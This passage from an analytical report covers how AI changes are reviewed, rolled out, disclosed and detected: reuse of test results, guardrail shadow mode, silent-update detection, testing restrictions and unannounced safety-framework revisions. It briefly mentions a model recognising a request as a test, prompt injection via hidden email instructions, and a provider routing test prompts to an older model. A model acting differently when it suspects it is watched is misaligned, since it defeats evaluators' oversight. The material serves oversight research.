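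Suppose the old and new versions of a model both refuse a request to steal data, but the new one shows much stronger signs of recognising the request as a test. Its refusal is then weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use, and reviewers who compared only the answers wouldn't know this.

The labels on these patterns are partly guesses, and researchers can't label everything a model computes. Retraining can also change how a model represents a concept, so researchers have to check the tools on each version. Outside testers often can't use the method because it requires access that companies rarely give.

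Examining a model's internals doesn't replace monitored use either. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview included a related test but missed the most concerning behaviour.

### Which old results still count

Repeating every test after every update would use up the time reviewers need for the risky changes. But an old result is only useful if it still applies to the new system. Reynolds recommends comparing what a company tested with what it now wants to make a claim about, across five features.

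| Feature | Question for the reviewer | Example of a difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Is it the same system? | The company tested the model alone but is releasing it with web search |
| Population | Are the requests of the same kind? | Testers asked short questions, but users upload long files |
| Conditions | Are the settings and instructions the same? | The new system prompt asks for shorter answers |
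| Outcome | Did the test measure the harm in question? | The test counted refusals, but the worry is flattery |
| Period | Does the result cover this version and date? | The search index has changed since the test |

If a feature has changed, the company needs new tests or evidence that the change doesn't matter. For common updates, the comparison is roughly as follows.

| Update | Results the company can usually reuse | Tests to repeat |
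|---|---|---|
| New menu colours | All tests of the model and its safeguards | None for safety |
| New safety classifier | Tests of the model without safeguards | Attacks on the complete system, and false alarms |
| Edited system prompt | Tests run without any system prompt | Behaviour with the new prompt |
| New tool | Tests of what the model can do without that tool | Misuse, and tasks that take many steps |
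| Retrained weights | Old scores, as a baseline only | All tests of the model and of the complete system |

The survey of robotics similarly recommends targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluation after changes to core behaviour or to what the robot is authorised to do.

Even if all five features match, two good results may not combine. Suppose the old model gives 100 harmful answers in 10,000 and the classifier catches 90 of them, so 10 reach users. A retrained model gives only 50. A reviewer who reuses the 90% figure would expect 5 to reach users. But if the new model's harmful answers are subtler and the classifier catches only half of them, 25 reach users, two and a half times as many as before, even though the model has improved and the classifier is unchanged. Reynolds calls this a failure of transmission and gives a similar example with lawyers checking an AI's drafts.

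In another invented example from Reynolds, a law firm tests an AI research assistant whose memos are all checked by lawyers. Of 200 final memos on one type of question, one has a serious defect. That gives a 95% upper bound of 2.35% on the rate of serious defects, within the firm's limit of 3%. On a second type of question, 18 of 200 are defective. The good result on the first type doesn't make up for the bad result on the second, and neither result is evidence about a later version of the model, which the firm hasn't tested.

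Engineers can sometimes safely reuse earlier test results. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates guardrails, which are systems that detect and block attacks on AI models. When engineers add a simple text-matching rule, they reuse stored scores from the unchanged detection models but recalculate the guardrail's final decisions. This saves computing time and still tests the new rule together with the existing models.

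### Running the new version quietly, then slowly

Cisco treats updates to the detection models themselves as riskier and rolls them out over several days or weeks. Swanda and colleagues list eight steps.

1. Engineers commit the new models and logic, which creates a new version of the guardrails.
2. They deploy it in a test environment beside the current version.
3. They run it on a curated set of prompts.
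4. The threat intelligence team and the models' owners review the differences between the two versions.
5. They correct systematic errors, such as harmless requests that it blocks, by updating the text-matching rules.
6. Once the errors have fallen to an acceptable level, they run the new version in shadow mode, where it processes live traffic but doesn't affect what customers get.
7. They analyse its performance, including any rise in the share of prompts it flags.
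8. They move customers over gradually and keep the old version ready for a rollback.

Cisco always installs a new version of a guardrail beside the old one rather than editing the one that is running, so engineers can return customers to exactly what they had before. Text-matching rules go through a faster process because their effects are easier to predict, but they still get a comparison and a gradual rollout. CrowdStrike released its content updates without a gradual rollout before its 2024 outage.

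Swanda and colleagues work for Cisco and describe their own product. They claim that customer use has validated it, but don't report how many bad updates it stopped or how many attacks it missed. The process seems sensible, but the paper can't show how much it helps.

Shadow mode works better for a guardrail than for a chatbot. A guardrail makes a decision about each message, so engineers can compare the two versions' decisions directly. A chatbot's answers affect what the user writes next, but in shadow mode the user sees only the old version's answers. Engineers therefore can't see whether the new version would slowly encourage a delusion over fifty messages. An AI agent in shadow mode also can't be allowed to send emails or delete files, so engineers don't find out what those actions would have led to.

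Staged rollout tests the new version with real users and limits how many of them a fault can hurt. But neither a staged rollout nor a rollback can undo some harms:

- a cyberattack or payment that an AI agent has completed
- dangerous instructions that a user has saved
- private information that the system has sent to someone else
- weights that outsiders have copied
- an injury to a person who followed the model's advice

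If a change could cause harm that can't be undone by switching the model off, the company needs good evidence before the first outside user gets access. xAI, for example, could switch Grok off, but people had already seen its posts. A company can also choose the first users carefully, since a random 1% of the public will include some people who want to misuse the model.

Companies should also practise the rollback. The survey of robotics points out that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training or time to use it, and recommends measuring how well people take over under a realistic workload. Reviewers could ask for a record of a recent rehearsal showing who started the rollback, how long it took and whether anything broke. They should also ask what the company would roll back to, since OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o returned users to another sycophantic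 version.

### Measured benefits and untested advice

Few of these methods have outcome data behind them, and the best experiments come from ordinary code review.

| Method | What researchers or companies have measured | What is still only recommended or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Put risky changes first | Position affected detection of one type of defect, but not another | That it helps with release packets |
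| Separate unrelated changes | Fewer false alarms in a small experiment, but no more defects found | That reviewers catch more dangerous changes |
| Compare versions item by item | Large movements behind a stable average, in data cited by Reynolds | That it prevents harmful releases |
| Shadow mode and staged rollout | No outcome figures from Swanda and colleagues | That Cisco's process stops bad updates |
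| Impact analysis and repeat tests | No measurements in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | That it keeps safety claims valid after a change |

Safety flags and named owners are also recommendations. A company could test them cheaply by planting a known harmful change in each of several old review packets, then giving half the reviewers a flagged list of changes and the other half an unflagged one.

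### A review packet for four hours

In this invented example, a company wants to release ten changes to a chatbot. Reviewers have four hours, and the owners have flagged two of the changes for safety. The tests have finished, so reviewers don't have to wait for results.

| Change | Owner | Safety flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let the chatbot send emails from a user's account | Ana | Yes |
| 2. Loosen the weapons classifier to reduce false alarms | Ben | Yes |
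| 3. Retry failed requests on a backup service | Chloe | No |
| 4. Ask for shorter answers in the system prompt | Dev | No |
| 5. Update the software that reads uploaded files | Eva | No |
| 6. Store web search results for longer | Femi | No |
| 7. Change the format of error logs | Gus | No |
| 8. Translate the menus into Polish | Hana | No |
| 9. Reword a billing message | Ivan | No |
| 10. Change the colour of a button | Jo | No |

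The reviewers divide the time like this:

- 20 minutes to read the whole list and compare it with the automatic record of differences
- 75 minutes on the email tool
- 75 minutes on the classifier
- 40 minutes on two unflagged changes drawn at random
- 20 minutes on test results for all ten changes together
- 10 minutes to write down the decision and the reasons for it

For the email tool, reviewers spend 15 minutes on the impact analysis, 40 minutes reading conversations in which an incoming email contains hidden instructions, and 20 minutes checking that the chatbot asks the user before it sends anything. For the classifier, they read 60 prompts that the old version blocked and the new one allows. At 45 seconds each, that takes 45 minutes, which leaves half an hour to try new attacks.

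The third change has a hidden problem because the backup service builds its system prompt from an old file that lacks the new instruction to ask before sending an email. Chloe thinks of the change as a reliability fix, and the code does what she intended. The email tool passes its review because the reviewers test it on the main service. The combined tests also pass, because no request fails during them and so none reaches the backup. If users make 50,000 email requests a day and 2% go through the backup, the chatbot will handle 1,000 a day without that instruction.

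In a random check, the reviewers draw two of the eight unflagged changes, so they have a 25% chance of picking Chloe's. If someone who spends 20 minutes on it has an 80% chance of spotting the old file, the overall chance of finding it is 20%. Checking more unflagged changes raises that chance but leaves less time for the flagged ones.

| Unflagged changes checked | Chance of finding the problem | Time left for each flagged change |
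|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95 minutes |
| 1 | 10% | 85 minutes |
| 2 | 20% | 75 minutes |
| 4 | 40% | 55 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 15 minutes |

A 20% chance of finding the problem is poor protection for one release, but repeated checks are more useful. If every weekly packet contained one problem like this, two checks a week would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one within ten weeks. The company would then know that the owners were missing risks and could change how they set the flags. Reviewers should make the draw after the owners have submitted the list, so that nobody knows beforehand which changes will get a closer look.

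They can also draw one change from the three most likely to affect what the model reads (numbers 3, 4 and 5) and one from the other five. This raises the chance of selecting Chloe's change from one in four to one in three, while still giving each of the other five a one in five chance.

If the reviewers find the old file, they have reason to doubt the other flags, but checking the six remaining unflagged changes would take another two hours. They could postpone the release or leave some changes out. Removing only Chloe's change would fix the known problem, but nobody would have tested the other nine without it, so the combined tests would have to run again. The owners should state in the packet which changes depend on one another, so that reviewers can drop one at the last minute without breaking the rest.

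## Can people outside the company tell what changed?

People outside a company have only what it publishes and what they can find by testing the system, while internal reviewers can ask for a full list of changes before a release. OpenAI promised in 2025 to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, but outsiders can't check that promise unless they can detect silent updates, which change users' experience of a system without a public notice tied to a version and date.

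### Scoring nine developers and seven hosts

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a survey of how well companies document changes to systems already in use. It covers nine developers that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services that run models for customers, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's.

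The developers' scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, safety tests and the retirement of old models, while hosts have four separate questions. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to each company's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. A co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores. This check would catch unsupported scores, but it doesn't show how often a second person scoring independently would have disagreed.

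The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Cohere and OpenAI each got about 62% of the points available to them, and Meta came last with 22%.

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Uses version names or dates to tell models apart | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version name that always means the same model | 5 of 9 |
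| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the system it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Companies record new models and price changes much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. Seven of the nine companies also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was using. A regulator who sees a dangerous answer in a chatbot therefore can't tell whether businesses that use the API are getting the same model.

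A low score means that Abraham and Bucknall found little public evidence, which is different from finding misconduct. Meta's API, for example, had a waiting list for part of the study.

### From GPT-5's system card to a dated version

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show where the link between a safety test and a product breaks. An outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI's published safety scores apply to the model answering their requests would go through these steps:

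1. They open the GPT-5 system card and find scores for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main.
2. They look at the API and find dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.
3. They try to match the two and can't, because OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which dated snapshot produced the scores.

OpenAI could fix this link by adding a date to the card. A harder problem would remain, because OpenAI itself supplies the model name returned with each answer, and outsiders have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name match the ones OpenAI tested.

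Anthropic came closest to fully linking its published evaluations to the model it released. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its full model names have referred to fixed snapshots, and the Claude Opus 4.7 card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that some of the scores don't describe the released model.

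Many customers use a general name, or alias, that the company can redirect to a newer model, instead of a fixed version. DeepSeek changed the model behind its alias deepseek-chat in ten documented releases over nineteen months. Customers get improvements without changing their software, but a hospital that tested the model in the first month could later be relying on one it had never tested. Only two of the nine developers published a central list of which version each alias currently pointed to.

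The same model can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Hosts may also quantise a model, storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory, which can affect its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used.

### What a content hash proves

The host Replicate has the best version identifiers in the survey. It labels each version with a content hash, a short string computed from the contents of a set of files. Changing a single character in the files changes the hash, and finding two different sets of files with the same hash is practically impossible. Old versions stay available, so an evaluator can record the hash of the version they tested and request that version again a year later.

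Abraham and Bucknall write that the evaluator can then verify that the model is bit-for-bit identical. I think this claim is slightly too strong. Someone with a copy of the files can recompute the hash, but a customer who sees only the answers still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Stronger proof would need something like specialised hardware that signs a record of the software it has loaded.

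A hash also covers only the files that went into it. If a company hashed only a model's weights, it could rewrite the system prompt or switch off a classifier without changing the hash. If it published separate hashes for the weights, prompt, classifiers and routing rules, readers could see which of these had changed. But deleting a comma from a prompt changes its hash as completely as deleting an instruction about suicide, so readers would still need a description of the change.

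### Asking the same question again

Outsiders can also look for changes without the company's help. A model's answers are usually partly random, so a tester can send the same prompt many times, record how often each answer comes up, and repeat the test later to compare the results.

Suppose a model asked to choose heads or tails picks heads 700 times out of 1,000. A month later it picks heads 25 times out of 50. If nothing had changed and the answers were independent, a difference at least that large would appear only about 0.3% of the time, so the tester has good reason to think something changed.

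The same idea works with longer answers. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of text generated from the same prompts at different times. It also proposes community-run observatories where developers would share these samples, which would divide the work of collecting them.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use short multiple-choice prompts to catch resellers who charge for one model and supply a cheaper one. They send five prompts 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. They tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

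That accuracy figure is a poor measure of false alarms because it averages fifteen substitutions with one honest case. A test that flagged every reseller for substitution would score about 94%. The researchers set their test to raise a false alarm in 5% of honest cases, which would lower the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

The test can't distinguish a different model from the same model with a new system prompt, and for some models even minor changes to the settings trigger it. This makes it less useful for supporting a fraud accusation against a reseller, but more useful for detecting silent updates of any kind.

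### Prompts on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer requests because it searches for prompts that make a model almost equally likely to produce either of two words next. The model gives each possible next word a score, and if the top two scores differ by *d*, the leading word's share of the choices between them is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)), where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness.

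When a model scores two words equally, each comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. If an update moves their scores apart by 0.05, the leading word comes up 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is hard to distinguish from half. At a temperature of 0.01, it comes up more than 99% of the time. A small change in the model is therefore easy to detect at low temperature, but only with prompts that started near a tie. If one word already had a clear lead, it would come up almost every time at low temperature both before and after the update.

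The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send each of five such prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
3. Send each prompt three more times whenever a check is due, and measure how far the new mix is from the old one.

Testers need several prompts because three responses to one prompt are too few to rule out chance. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, all three responses to a prompt will match 25% of the time. With five independent prompts, this would happen on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

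Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models that they had altered by different amounts. It reached an AUC of 0.9, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen altered model as more changed than an unaltered one 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. At that cost, the next-best method that uses only a model's answers reached 0.61.

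An AUC of 0.9 still allows many false alarms when checks are frequent. A tester who checks hourly runs 8,760 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues dealt with this in their live trial by counting only changes that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight such changes. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, a switch from one Mistral model to another. The other seven may well be real but are unconfirmed. The trial also covered only cheap models, so it can't show how often companies change their most capable ones.

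### What these tests miss

A repeated-prompt test can show that a system has changed since the tester's first sample. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that such a test doesn't establish which model produced that first sample. The test therefore can't repair the broken link in the GPT-5 example.

Outsiders can better tell whether a model has changed when its developer has published the weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with those of an authentic copy that the tester runs. According to *AgentProv* (2026), an earlier comparison with a trusted reference flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models. Outsiders can't run a similar check on OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models.

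Changes that affect few requests are also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so 250 test requests would have included two affected ones on average. But affected users tended to stay on the faulty servers, so many testers would have seen no bad answers.

Safety classifiers pose a similar problem. If a company weakened its weapons classifier, questions about heads and tails would get the same answers as before. To detect the change, a tester would have to send prompts close to what the classifier blocks, and the company might suspend their account. A company that recognised the test prompts could also send them to an older model.

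As with any measure of drift, someone still has to read the answers to judge whether a change made the system more dangerous.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Six of the nine developers in the Silent Updates survey have terms that could restrict independent testing. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking.

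Counting both kinds of clause together probably overstates how much testing the companies forbid, since a university that monitors a model isn't building a rival to it. But a researcher without a lawyer may avoid testing rather than risk breaking the terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between two competitors, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

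Abraham and Bucknall also propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, alongside their three triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation. To qualify, researchers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. The safe harbour seems worth having even if companies rarely enforce clauses that restrict such testing, because the threat of enforcement could be enough to deter researchers.

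### When the rules for sign-off change

Companies also revise the safety frameworks that govern their sign-offs. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how much a reader could learn about these changes from the company's own account of each revision.

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven developers. For each of 710 commitments, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added it. For each material change, meaning one that altered what the commitment required, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would know about it.

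| Developer | Change to the framework | What the developer told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Replaced "do not release" for high-risk models with release after mitigations | The change itself |
| Google DeepMind | Removed the example "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic | Dropped the fourfold-compute trigger for a full assessment | The new reporting schedule, but not the loss of the trigger |
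| OpenAI | Weakened a commitment to enable external research and government access | Nothing about this commitment |

Zhu calls the first kind of change "announced", the middle two "partially announced" and the last "silent". Developers had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 (30%) were silent. Another 134 were partially announced, and counting those as silent raises the share to 64%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

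Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or moved the commitment. On the stricter count, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the looser count, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So developers were vaguer when they loosened commitments, but there is little evidence that they were more likely to omit these changes altogether.

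### How firm are the 64% and the 30%?

The coding required a lot of judgement. Zhu had a Claude model do a first pass and then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Three more Claude runs produced disagreements on 249 rows, and Zhu examined all of these again. Fresh runs of the same Claude model then coded those rows without access to the earlier answers, and Zhu changed 37 more rows as a result.

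The re-examination and this last check reduced the looser estimate from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu moved changes from silent to partially announced. The stricter estimate fell only from 67% to 64%. I therefore put more weight on the stricter estimate, though it treats a vague mention as no mention. It also depends on how finely Zhu divided the documents, falling to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

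No person other than Zhu independently coded the documents. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the results and settled the disputes. Anthropic, one of the companies under study, made all the models Zhu used. Zhu has published the documents, codes and reasons, so other researchers can check them.

Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's list. When Zhu traced one of these revisions, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries omitted one and were vague about another. Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, version 3.0. By the stricter count, 58 of that version's 86 material changes were silent.

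Readers also need the old text to check what changed. Anthropic keeps a changelog for a separate compliance document, but it had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers could not check the changelog against them. Companies had also replaced nine framework files without giving them new version labels. Most of those edits were trivial, but in one, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

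California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying their frameworks. The EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. Zhu points out that a company can satisfy either rule with a general explanation, and proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. That would take little work, since the people who revised the document already know what they changed.

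### What a company can reasonably keep secret

Fully disclosing every change would sometimes make users less safe. If a company announced which trick got past its weapons classifier, people could try the trick on other companies' models. Publishing the test prompts would help attackers find requests that the tests don't cover, and would let developers train their models to pass. Companies also have a commercial interest in hiding training methods that competitors could copy.

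These are good reasons to withhold technical details, but they rarely justify hiding the fact that something changed. The trade-secret argument is also weaker for some layers than for others. Anthropic, for example, publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so it evidently considers any competitive harm acceptable.

A company could give different people different amounts of information. For a change to a weapons classifier, the division might look like this:

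| Information | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Date, affected products and new version number | Everyone, on the day of the change |
| Whether the classifier now blocks more or less | Everyone, after a delay if immediate notice would help attackers |
| Test prompts, detailed results and attacks that still work | Outside evaluators and regulators, in confidence |
| Training methods and source code | Evaluators who need them, under stricter controls |

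Content hashes could connect the public and confidential records. A company could publish the hash of a secret system prompt and give the prompt itself to an evaluator, who would recompute the hash and check that it matched. If the company later showed a regulator a different prompt for the same date, the regulator would notice the mismatch. Outsiders could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess against the published hash, so the company should add random text to a short prompt before hashing it.

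The EU already has part of such a system. Companies that sign its code must send each framework update to the AI Office within five business days, so the office could compare the versions. But confidential disclosure helps the public only if the recipients have the time and independence to act on it. Outside evaluators often depend on the company for access, and a regulator may have too few staff to read everything it gets. The regulator could at least publish how many updates it received, examined and questioned, without revealing their contents.
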